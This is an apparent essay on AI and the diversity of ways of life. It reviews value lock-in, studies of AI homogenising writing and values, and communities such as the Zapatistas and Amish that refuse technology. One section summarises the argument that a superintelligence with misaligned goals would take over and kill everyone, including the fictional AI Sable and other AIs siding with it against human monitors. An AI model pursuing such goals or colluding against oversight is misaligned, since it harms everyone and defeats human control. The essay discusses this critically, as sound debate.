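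In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of the argument. He said that immortality is not enough to keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and gradually stops working properly.

Checking against a stored original partly answers this objection, because the original doesn't learn. But an AI that hasn't learned anything for 300 years may not understand present-day cases. Officials could teach it about the present, but then it too might change its view of what the constitution means. Lock-in is still possible, but because of this problem it might not last forever. Hanson also warned that any central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in might become permanent and so cause it.

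MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, and that most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The scheme for a permanent constitution assumes that people can make an AI pursue exactly the goal they give it, and some researchers think nobody knows how to do that.

### Everyone dies

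In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligence. He now thinks they can't reliably give it any goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if a superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out their reasoning and where it could fail.

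Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI systems. A program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program protects its queen. These goals may not be the ones its makers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, yet humans ended up craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as far from its training, and they expect it to have little use for people in pursuing them. They think it would easily win any conflict, because it would think thousands of times faster than humans, copy itself in minutes and use science that humans haven't discovered.

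Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers, whereas AI developers can stop a training run, test the system and change it. He also doubts that great intelligence guarantees victory. Cheaper AI systems could watch a dangerous one for signs of plotting, laboratories could improve their security, and billions of people and other AI systems would resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other systems might side with the superintelligence, since nobody would know how to control them either.

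The hardest disagreement is about whether developers can learn as they go, using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any system people can safely test must differ from one that could kill everybody. They compare relying on such tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp break between weak and dangerous systems, and that gradual progress would give people time to correct their mistakes. The speed of improvement matters here too. If a safety team spends six months studying a new system, the next one it faces will be about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

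The book tells the story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still open when the book came out. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI, Claude. No takeover followed, but this is weak evidence against the book, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and lack the means or the motive to seize power. The proof better supports one of Kraus's complaints, that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and the story's world has no meaningful AI laws. Europe had passed its AI Act before any real system reached Sable's level in mathematics.

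Collier is harsher in *More Was Possible*, finding many of the book's examples confused and some of its premises unexplained. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that his chance of dying because of AI was 99.5 percent, but none of the book's arguments supports a figure that precise. Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Here it makes no difference which reading of "many worlds" a person accepts, because a village that had refused every chatbot and data centre would die along with everyone else. That is why some people want to stop the technology everywhere.

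### One ruler, many ways of life

If people survive, a single ruler could still leave them free to live in different ways. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy. It might be a machine that people hardly noticed, enforcing a few background rules. Alexander's UniGov, with the only army in its archipelago, would be a singleton. Bostrom thought a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies so that one that went wrong could learn from the others.

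Many powers can become as alike as the fish farmers, and Hanson thinks competition may make values alike too in the long run. Bostrom would call even this a singleton if all advanced cultures shared the same basic goals and acted on them. His definition is broad enough that his hypothesis could come true without anyone taking power.

Rival powers could also fix a single rule by agreement. Suppose two superpowers, each afraid that the other will cut off its supply of metals, sign a treaty that keeps every large deposit open to mining, and have AI systems enforce it permanently. Neither government would rule the other, but no community in either country could refuse a mine. The villagers at the foot of Ausangate would be better off under a singleton that left them alone.

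They would struggle to hold the singleton to its promises, because they couldn't appeal to another state or move to one. An AI-enforced constitution could help, because the method that might keep a tyrant in power could also guarantee every people its territory. But its drafters would have to define, once, what counts as a people and where a territory ends. Mushkani worries about fixed categories that the people affected cannot revise, and these definitions might last for thousands of years. If the drafters described Ausangate as land belonging to the villagers, the guarantee would protect the mountain from the mine, but the villagers could not correct the description.

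## Whether AI is making cultures more alike

People who disagree about AI and the pluriverse often disagree about what AI is already doing. The Captain thinks it spreads majority taste, and Escobar expects it to weaken the ties that make people who they are. Researchers in pluralistic alignment hope that better training can prevent much of this. Evidence could support or undermine all of these claims, and researchers have begun to collect it, mostly by comparing texts.

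### What language models take to exist

In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a picture of a tree. They asked again after telling it they were from Iran, and then asked in Persian. The pictures took on the model's version of an Iranian look, but each still showed a lone trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. To be fair to Iranians, a developer could add Iranian landscapes and still leave out the fungi and neighbouring trees that some people consider part of what a tree is. The researchers therefore began a fourth request by stating that everything in the world is connected.

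Haghighi and colleagues use the pictures only to illustrate the idea. For their analysis, they put 14 questions to four chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard. When asked what a human is, the chatbots started from a biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views. The chatbots usually named specific Western schools of thought but grouped others together as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". Haghighi and colleagues conclude that other accounts of the world can be present in the training data but stay hidden unless a user asks for them. They asked each chatbot each question only once and don't present the exercise as a representative audit. The chatbots are now several generations old.

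In a newer study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a psychological questionnaire that 5,171 adults had already answered. One of its four scales measures whether people see the world as alive and intentional or as mechanical and indifferent. Nazario Turpo's account of Ausangate would belong near the "alive" end. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales, and the gap was largest on this one.

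The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may be responsible. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The raw version scored within the human range on the "alive" scale, and the assistant scored below it. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a questionnaire can't show what a model would tell a villager about a mine. The average of 5,171 adults is also a poor guide to what people in any particular village believe.

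On a second survey, with 42 questions about human nature, knowledge and society, the eight models' answers matched on about half of the possible positions. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese developers, gave answers that supported collectivism, so defaults differ somewhat between models.

### How alike the answers are

Researchers usually measure how similar two texts are by having a program turn each one into a long list of numbers and then comparing the lists. The comparison gives a score, where a value near 1 means the texts are very close and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

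In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this method on more than 70 models. They gave each model 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

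These scores are less striking when a fairer comparison is used. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent exceeded 0.8. Two texts can therefore score high just because they answer the same question in a similar style. The original study's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some sameness remained.

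Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of them included a river. That is very repetitive, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Without knowing how often people given the same request choose a river, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than their users or simply resemble them. The researchers ran a small online pilot to find out, but did not use it as a comparison because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from AI.

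### What suggestions do to writers

Repetitive output from AI models matters to a culture only if it changes what people do. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested whether AI suggestions change how people write. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, plus an email asking a boss for leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

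The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 when neither writer had AI and 0.54 when both did. To find out which group's writing AI had changed more, the researchers compared writers who had AI with writers from the other country who didn't. AI moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small.

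They also trained a program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5 percent when they wrote with it. For the emails, which mentioned no festivals or foods, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, although this comparison rests on only 118 emails. Better grammar did not explain the change.

The texts suggest that religious detail was lost when Indians wrote with AI. Those who wrote about Diwali without it often described the festival's religious meaning and the rituals of worship. One who wrote with AI liked the festival "because of the lights and sweets". The model's most common suggestions for a favourite festival included Christmas, though it offered Indian suggestions once a writer had given it some Indian context. Indian writers also accepted more suggestions than Americans, and each suggestion sped up their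 writing less.

This is good evidence that a model's defaults can pull writers in one direction while they use it. But the participants were online workers in a single session, and nobody checked whether the Indian writers later celebrated Diwali differently.

Outside the laboratory, the clearest changes are in wording. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT-4.1 model complete the second halves of news sentences, noted which words it used far more than journalists had, and tracked the top 20 for each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the use of these words rose by 15.1 percent on average, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5 percent. The increase appeared in 26 of the 34 languages, and in 24 of them the model overused verbs meaning something like "emphasise". A German and a Romanian newspaper can both use such verbs more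 often and still report on different things. The study did not include Quechua or Tzotzil.

Scientists' English shows a similar change. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of researchers' native languages are weaker in abstracts from the AI era, and that these traces weaken further when a model rewrites the abstracts.

Ideas seem to be converging less than words. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined programs that people submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The code grew more alike, but Burtch found no such trend in how contestants approached the problems. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw AI suggestions borrowed words and structure from them, but similarity in meaning did not consistently rise. These findings are only partly reassuring, because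 the Diwali texts left out the worship, which changes what a text is about.

### Whether the effect lasts

Few studies follow the same people for more than a day, and their findings conflict. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks for a week, with a follow-up 30 days later. The ideas of those who used ChatGPT became more alike and remained so after the researchers took it away.

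Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no such effect among 211 undergraduates who had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. Essays by students who were allowed AI were no more alike than the others. A week later, when everyone wrote without help, a detector found no more AI-like text in one group than in the other. The tasks may explain the difference between the studies. Students in this experiment most often used AI to explain concepts, which leaves the writing to the student, while the 2024 students used it to come up with ideas.

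AI might also change what people care about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and others read a fixed, AI-written text. Although the researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything, people who had talked to one then gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their ties and duties to others. The shift was between a third and a half of a standard deviation.

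Escobar's theory would predict a shift in this direction, since he thinks modern design produces people who see themselves as individuals. But the shift had almost vanished by the next task, which people did without AI. People also didn't become detectably more alike. If one person scores 3 on a scale and another 5, and both move up by 0.4, they are still 2 points apart. Effects may last longer when a chatbot is designed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a five-minute chat with such a chatbot changed people's moral judgments for two weeks, while a neutral chat had no effect.

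Ten minutes of conversation with a chatbot can't show the effects of talking to chatbots for ten years. Small shifts might add up, or people might get used to chatbots and discount what they say.

### Sameness that came before AI

Some apparent effects of AI are measurement errors. Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit began to sound more alike after ChatGPT appeared, but withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The program that turned comments into numbers made longer comments score as more similar, whatever their topic. Conservatives' comments got shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so their similarity scores, which had been falling, levelled off at about the time ChatGPT arrived.

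Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments still reproduced 81 percent of the difference that Liu had reported between conservatives and liberals. After correcting for length, they found that the two groups had grown more alike, but between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

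The error doesn't undermine every study. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 and judged the risk greatest in those that track change over time, where text length tends to drift. The risk is much lower in experiments that use a suitable program to compare groups at a single point in time, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Liu and Shu also rechecked a well-known 2024 experiment and confirmed its finding that writers who received an idea from AI produced stories more similar to one another.

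AI can also strengthen a convention people already had. Burtch found that Kaggle contestants increasingly choose 42 when they need an arbitrary starting number. Programmers had been doing this for years as a joking reference to Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and AI systems probably learned it from them.

Schools and mass media have made far larger changes than any of these. In the nineteenth century most people in western Brittany spoke Breton. French schools punished children for using it, work in the towns and for the state required French, and in the decades after 1945 most parents stopped passing the language on. Radio and television, mostly in French, reached homes where the shift to French was already under way. A researcher in 1970 who blamed the decline of Breton entirely on television would have missed most of the causes, and one who blames AI today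 could make the same mistake.

### Tools that could keep differences alive

The same systems can also produce variety when people ask for it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some simple rewordings, such as telling a model to write as a poet known for startling images, cut the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a 171-word text about mindfulness, interconnection and care, the models' answers on whether the world is alive moved closer to the human average. So a model can describe a living world, but unless the developer changes the default, users have to know to ask for it.

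Models also adapt to people. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines real conversations in eight languages and reports that ChatGPT moved towards its users' style about two to three times as much as they moved towards its own. This counts against the simple view that everyone learns to talk like the machine. But a chatbot that copies a villager's phrasing may still disregard her beliefs about the world, for example by treating a mountain as only rock when she considers it more than that.

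Knowing about a model's leanings may help people resist them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on writing suggestions after seeing a list of values presented as the AI's own.

The most important benefits could be for small languages. Translation might let a Quechua speaker deal with a Spanish-speaking ministry without giving up Quechua at home. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) suggests that language models could help communities in India record dialects, preserve scripts and build their own models. It also warns that multilingual models often use English concepts internally when processing other languages. Even a fluent translation could therefore lose the distinction between the Hungarian words for an older and a younger brother. Translation could also weaken the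 case for hiring officials who speak Quechua, so it might either help or harm the language.

### From similar texts to a lost way of life

So far, the evidence shows that AI models often give similar answers and, in some settings, make people's writing more alike. One good experiment found a pull towards American habits. This evidence doesn't show that ways of life are disappearing. The villagers near Ausangate could lose the mountain to a mine even if they kept their own way of writing, and they could go on making offerings to it while using AI to email the ministry in standard Spanish.

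The Breton case suggests that changes in language use and schooling would have to happen in between. In language shift, parents stop speaking their language to their children. For AI to cause this, a child who asks a chatbot for help in Spanish would have to end up using less Quechua with her family and friends too. In schools, teachers might replace lessons from local elders with AI-made ones that describe a mountain only as a rock formation.

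Law matters because officials can base decisions on how a situation is described. If a ministry used AI to summarise objections to the mine, and the summaries repeatedly left out the villagers' argument that it would anger the mountain, the villagers could lose because officials never saw that argument. Livelihoods may matter most. Whatever chatbots tell them, people who can no longer earn a living from alpacas will move to the city, and their children will grow up without the pastures.

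None of the studies above measures any of these four changes. Contractor and Reyes measured how much students learned about topics such as gene editing, not whether a school was replacing one body of knowledge with another. *Technohybridism* (2026), which argues that AI is standardising meaning across societies, acknowledges that research on AI-assisted communication usually covers single sessions or limited samples. The idea that similar texts lead to lost ways of life is therefore still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, since schools and broadcasters have helped cause such losses before.

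### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to follow whole communities for years and compare places that adopt AI at different times. Suppose 40 Quechua-speaking villages take part, and a random half get cheap access to a chatbot three years before the rest. At the start, 70 percent of children in both groups speak Quechua with one another. Three years later, 60 percent do in the villages with the chatbot and 64 percent do in the others. The chatbot would then account for about four points of the ten-point drop, and the other six would have been lost anyway to schools, roads or television. If the villages with the chatbot had kept more of their Quechua than the others, the result would support the view that AI is a tool for small languages.

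Besides language, the researchers would have to record what schools teach, who still herds animals, how land disputes end, and whether young people take part in the offerings. Some villages could receive a chatbot that works in Quechua and treats the mountain as the villagers do. This would show whether the harm comes from AI in general or from its defaults. The villagers should help choose the measures, because an outsider's index of "culture" could leave out what they most fear losing.

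Researchers would also need to measure differences within villages separately from differences between them. Young people in one village might grow less alike, as some take up Korean pop music and others evangelical Christianity, while the villages as a whole become more alike. A single similarity score for all the texts could hide both changes.

Researchers would have to take the first measurements before people start using chatbots, and that is getting harder. Schaeffer and colleagues could not get a reliable human sample for three short writing prompts.

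## Whether communities can refuse a technology their neighbours adopt

A village that found chatbots were weakening its language might decide to keep them out. Autonomous design assumes that a community can make such a decision and keep to it while its neighbours adopt the technology. The Zapatistas have governed themselves beside a hostile state for more than thirty years, but they refused the government's rule and money while welcoming tractors and clinics. Their record is therefore better evidence about living beside a stronger power than about refusing a technology.

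### How the Zapatistas held on

Zapatista self-government began with seized land. *El movimiento zapatista y la redefinición de la política agraria en Chiapas* (Reyes Ramos, 2001) cites official records of 312 occupied properties in the conflict zone by the end of 1994. Most were cattle ranches, and together they covered about 31,000 hectares, or roughly 100 each. Peasant groups outside the EZLN took land in 55 other municipalities during the same period.

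Some people suffered badly because of this. By early February 1994 about 20,000 people had fled their homes. Some who had left Altamirano, a Zapatista-held area, said the rebels had threatened them to make them either join or abandon their land. Reyes Ramos also argues that the new disputes mostly set peasants against smallholders and communal farmers of another party, organisation or religion, and less often against large landowners.

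In December 1994 the EZLN declared 38 autonomous municipalities. The army attacked the following February and tried to capture the group's leaders. According to Ojarasca (2026), the indigenous affairs supplement of the newspaper La Jornada, large protests began in Mexico and abroad the next day. A month later Congress passed a law on dialogue that is still in force. The state's restraint was never complete. In December 1997 paramilitaries killed 45 people at Acteal, most of them women and children from a pacifist group sympathetic to the Zapatistas, and in 1998 police and soldiers raided several autonomous municipalities.

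After Congress gutted the San Andrés Accords in 2001, the Zapatistas stopped waiting for legal recognition. In 2003 they opened five regional centres called *caracoles* (snails), each with a Council of Good Government whose members took turns in office. They added seven more in 2019. According to the EZLN in *Twentieth and Last Part* (Enlace Zapatista, 2023), the seized land improved people's diet first, then health care, schools and government. Families farmed for themselves, while collective work paid for medical equipment, training and the costs of holding office.

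The EZLN abolished the municipalities and the councils in late 2023. Each community now has its own local government, which answers to the village assembly. Larger bodies meet only when the local ones ask them to. In Enlace Zapatista's *Ninth Part* (2023), the EZLN says that thousands of local governments have replaced a few dozen municipalities, and that it has prepared its towns to survive "even isolated from each other".

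In *The Reorganization of Zapatista Autonomy*, Baschet, a historian who sympathises with the movement, attributes the change partly to danger, above all from organised crime. He also says that officials had started to decide things themselves, and that proposals were no longer passing properly between them and the villages. He does not know which reason mattered more. He thinks it would be naive to suppose that the EZLN has the strength or the territory it had in 1994 or 2003, so the thousands of new governments are not a sign of growth.

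### Land that belongs to nobody

The other change concerns property. The EZLN has set aside part of the seized land as "common", with no owner, and lends it in turns to Zapatistas and non-Zapatistas. Neighbouring communities must agree first. Nobody may sell the land, grow drugs on it or let a company in, and paramilitaries may not take part. Whoever works a plot keeps the harvest but leaves any buildings for the next group.

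Baschet suggests a practical motive for sharing land. The Zapatistas never obtained legal title to the land they took, so officials can offer benefits to a rival peasant group if it claims a plot. A group that already farms the plot every few months has less reason to attack the Zapatistas who share it. Ojarasca reports that the Zapatistas have even lent land to families who left the movement. Since November 2025, people from several parties and religions have also helped build a hospital with an operating theatre.

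The EZLN's own argument for common land is about inheritance. If a man with title to 20 hectares has four children, and each of them has four, the children get five hectares each and the grandchildren one and a quarter. By the EZLN's account, the government's tree-planting programme, Sembrando Vida, pays only people who can prove they hold two hectares, so sons press their fathers to divide the land early. Some then sell the title to pay a smuggler for the journey to the United States, and come home with no land to farm. In La Jornada's *We have to return to where there was life* (2024), Subcomandante Moisés presents common land as a return to the way his grandparents farmed.

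Common ownership stops land from being legally divided, but the amount of land stays the same, so a growing population would still have to make do with shorter turns using it or smaller harvests.

### What threatens the Zapatistas now

Baschet attributes the movement's survival above all to its members' determination, but also to its alliances, its outside supporters and its weapons, which it has hardly used since 1994. Outside support has shrunk. Ten years after the uprising, the historian Juan Pedro Viqueira had already described a large fall in foreign aid and a collapse in coffee prices, in *Las comunidades indígenas de Chiapas a diez años del levantamiento neozapatista*. He concluded that the movement was no longer a real route to justice and that many people were leaving for the United States.

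Emigration reached Zapatista communities in the late 1990s. At first they united against it, but *Between the Zapatista and American Dreams* (Aquino Moreschi 2009) reports that they had since become more open to members who left. That was probably wise, since a movement that treats every migrant as a deserter also loses the money migrants send home. They were also admitting that land and dignity did not give every young person what they wanted. Part of the problem, according to Mexico News Daily's *In fighting globalism, the Zapatistas brought the world to Chiapas*, is that traditional farming does not bring in enough to live on. The anthropologist Gaspar Morquecho, cited in *Rebel Zapatista Autonomous Municipalities*, blames the movement's growing isolation from other organisations for young people leaving to look for work or education.

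Accounts agree that armed crime has become a grave threat but differ on who is behind it. Moisés (2023) called migrant smuggling a business of the authorities and advised supporters against visiting for the thirtieth anniversary. Tornel (2025), in *Tejer redes de rebeldía y sembrar la esperanza*, describes the army, drug traffickers and paramilitaries as working together. Mexico Solidarity's *Zapatismo*, an interview with the anthropologist Leonardo Toledo, attributes the new threats to internal forces, not the Mexican government. Mexico News Daily reports that smugglers of drugs and people found the area attractive because it had no federal troops. The absence of troops protected the Zapatistas from the army, but it may also have helped bring in criminals who respect neither the Zapatistas nor the army.

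The dispute with the state intensified in the autumn of 2026. According to SinEmbargo's *Gobiernos impiden reunión con buscadoras en CdMx, acusa EZLN* (2026), the EZLN accused federal, state and municipal authorities of using threats, arrests and damage to communal land to stop it from travelling to the capital to meet mothers searching for Mexico's disappeared. By late November, 1,551 Zapatistas were on their way. The Captain stayed behind to guard the communities, as unomasuno's *Capitán Marcos se queda en Chiapas para proteger comunidades ante violencia* (2026) reports, and Moisés threatened larger actions unless officials stopped the loss of land to a new highway from Palenque to San Cristóbal. Zócalo's *EZLN arremete contra la 4T por desaparecidos y lanza ultimátum a Sheinbaum* (2026) calls this an ultimatum to the president. The interior ministry said that the travellers' rights to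 move and protest were guaranteed, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Zapatistas regresan a Chiapas y posponen para este domingo su viaje* (2026). Those rights do not include the right to refuse a road, which is what the villagers wanted.

### The Amish and the telephone

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, come much closer to refusing particular machines. Each church district of a few dozen families has its own rules, which its baptised members reaffirm twice a year. They judge a device mainly by what it would do to the group. If members owned cars, they could live far apart and spend their days among strangers, so the church forbids owning one but lets people hire a driver. Many districts keep telephones out of the home but allow a shared one in a shed by the road. A farmer can still call the vet, but has to walk to a neighbour's house for a chat. This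 protects the tie between neighbours that Escobar fears AI will weaken, without giving up the telephone altogether.

The Amish can refuse technologies their neighbours adopt partly because they live under a state that protects them. They are pacifists and rely on American police and courts to defend their farms. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the national pension system in 1965. In 1972, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. Well over four in five Amish children later choose baptism and stay. That figure may overstate support for the Amish way of life, because leaving is hard for a young adult with eight years of schooling whose family and friends all belong to the church.

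The Amish are also far from self-sufficient. Their numbers double about every twenty years, and farmland near the older settlements has become too expensive for most young couples. Many men now build houses or furniture for outsiders, and some use mobile phones for work. They have kept their rules by changing how they earn a living, and they depend on neighbours who have money to spend.

### Peoples who refuse nearly everything

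Indigenous peoples in voluntary isolation turn away visitors as well as machines. The best known are the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, where Indian law forbids outsiders to land. They refuse contact but use foreign material that reaches them without it, such as iron from wrecked ships, which they make into arrowheads.

Outsiders can only infer that isolated peoples' isolation is voluntary, because nobody can ask them. In the Amazon, many isolated groups descend from people who fled the slave raids and killings of the rubber boom, a century or more ago. Their caution is sensible, since roughly half of the Nahua of Peru died, mostly of respiratory diseases, after loggers reached them in the 1980s. Since 1987 Brazil's policy has been to leave isolated peoples alone and guard their land. It set aside about 8,000 hectares for one man after settlers had killed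 the rest of his people, and he lived there alone until his death in 2022. A group can refuse contact only while it has somewhere left to go, and the Ayoreo whom Bessire met came out of isolation because other people were clearing their forest.

### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan the favourite example of a country that turned away from a weapon. Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were fielding thousands of gunners. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s, it required gunsmiths to be licensed and ordered fewer and fewer guns. According to Perrin, the warrior class preferred the sword, which suited its idea of honour and its rank above commoners.

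Historians of Japan have doubted much of this. Japan had stopped an arms race more than it had given up guns. More than two centuries of near-unbroken peace gave its rulers little reason to buy or improve weapons, regardless of how they felt about swords, but they kept arsenals and schools of gunnery. David Howell's article "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) describes guns as common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer.

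Japan could go without modernising its guns because the Tokugawa had no serious rival at home and the European powers were far away. In 1853 American warships steamed into Edo Bay, and by 1868 Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles.

### When refusal lasted

| Case | What protected the refusal | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Zapatistas | Seized land, arms, outside supporters, a state that mostly held back | Crime, roads, emigration, no legal title |
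| Amish | Courts and police, privately owned farms, rules that members enforce | Land prices, mobile phones |
| Isolated peoples | Remoteness, state bans on entry | Disease, loggers, miners |
| Tokugawa Japan | Peace at home, distance from rivals | Stronger foreign navies |

In every case, people had a territory where their own rules applied, and anyone strong enough to overrun it either could not easily reach it or chose to leave it alone. In making that choice, American judges cited religious freedom, while the Mexican government gave way to protesters. None of the smaller groups could have won a war against the state around it. The EZLN's rifles made attacking it more dangerous, but the protests of February 1995 probably did more to end the government's offensive.

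Refusal also lasted longer where people took what they needed and decided for themselves how to use it, as with the telephone in the shed, the Zapatista operating theatre and the iron arrowheads. Under a rule against everything modern, the Amish would have lost their customers and Zapatista children would have died. Refusal was also easier to sustain where members could see when somebody broke a rule and young people could make a living at home.

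These cases are a biased sample, because groups that refused and disappeared left fewer traces. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, had skill, local sympathy and a real grievance, but no territory. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The four groups that survived can suggest which conditions matter, but not how often refusal succeeds.

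### Stronger neighbours

AI could weaken the restraint of stronger neighbours by making attacks easier and less dangerous for them. The army that moved against the Zapatistas in 1995 had to send soldiers into forest that the rebels knew better. Drones and image-analysis software would reduce the rebels' advantage and put fewer soldiers at risk. Protesters could still make an attack politically damaging for a government, provided they heard about it and the government cared what they thought, but armed gangs do not answer to voters.

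Something like this has already started. On 20 October 2026 an office of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights warned about drones, AI, satellite links and biometric systems in the territories of Latin American communities. AIthropology Lab's *Caring for the Worlds That Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming* (2026) summarises the warning and cases from the press. Illegal miners have used satellite connections to organise supplies and payments, and sellers have offered them mercury through social media. Drones have reportedly flown over indigenous communities caught up in conflicts about illegal logging. Most of these examples involve drones and internet access more than AI, so they show that remoteness protects communities less than it used to, but not how much AI contributes to the change.

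Neighbours' growing wealth is a slower threat because it can raise the price of land. Suppose a farm costs ten years of a community's income today. If land prices rise with the neighbours' incomes by 10 percent a year and the community's income grows by 5 percent, the same farm will cost about 20 years of income after 15 years and about 40 after 30. This would hurt the Amish badly because they need new farms for their children. Communities whose land nobody can sell would be safer, so the Zapatistas' rule against selling common land looks better designed than private ownership in this respect. The rule does not protect against expropriation, which is how governments acquire the land for most highways.

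### Phones and data centres

Amish rules work best on things that neighbours can see. A car in the yard or a wire to the house is hard to hide, but a teenager can keep a phone in a pocket and use a chatbot on it unseen. The EZLN lists the mobile phone, along with the plot, the shop and the livestock, among the things a family works with for its own benefit. It has detailed rules for common land, but in that list it sets none for how people may use a phone. A village that wanted to refuse chatbots would be trying to reject one use of a device it had already accepted.

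A shared AI terminal, like the shared telephones some Amish communities keep in sheds, might work better than a ban. A village could put one in the school or clinic, agree on what people may use it for, and keep AI out of the rest of village life. Indigenous communities have run shared technology before. In 2013 Talea de Castro, a Zapotec town in Oaxaca that commercial companies had declined to serve, set up its own mobile network. But any such rule covers only the village's own use. AI would still affect the villagers if a bank, a coffee buyer or a ministry used it to make decisions about them.

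Data centres need land, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling, so they raise the older question of who controls a place. People who live near them have one advantage over people who live near mines, because a company can build a data centre in many places or cool it differently, while it can only mine ore where the ore is. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, residents fought a Google data centre that had rights to draw up to 169 litres of water a second. In 2024 an environmental court ordered officials to reconsider the permit, and Google said it would start over with an air-cooled design.

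The same mobility lets a company go around a refusal. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a plan to bring a large data centre into the city and supply it with water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and went ahead with a version that needed far less water. The vote protected the city's water but did not stop the data centre. A company that does leave may build near a community with weaker legal representation. The copper deposits and dams that supply its cables and power are much harder to move.

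### Two ways to read the record

On a pessimistic reading, communities could refuse a technology only where stronger powers left them alone, and AI will leave fewer such places. Cheap surveillance will reach remote areas, and automated forces can attack without many soldiers having to be persuaded to fight. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, governments will also have less reason to listen to protesters like those who stopped the army in 1995. Young people will see their neighbours' lives on the devices they carry and compare them with their own. Japan had about three centuries between getting its first guns and facing American warships. A community that refuses AI may have only a few years before it faces a similar threat, if AI capability grows as fast as some forecasters expect.

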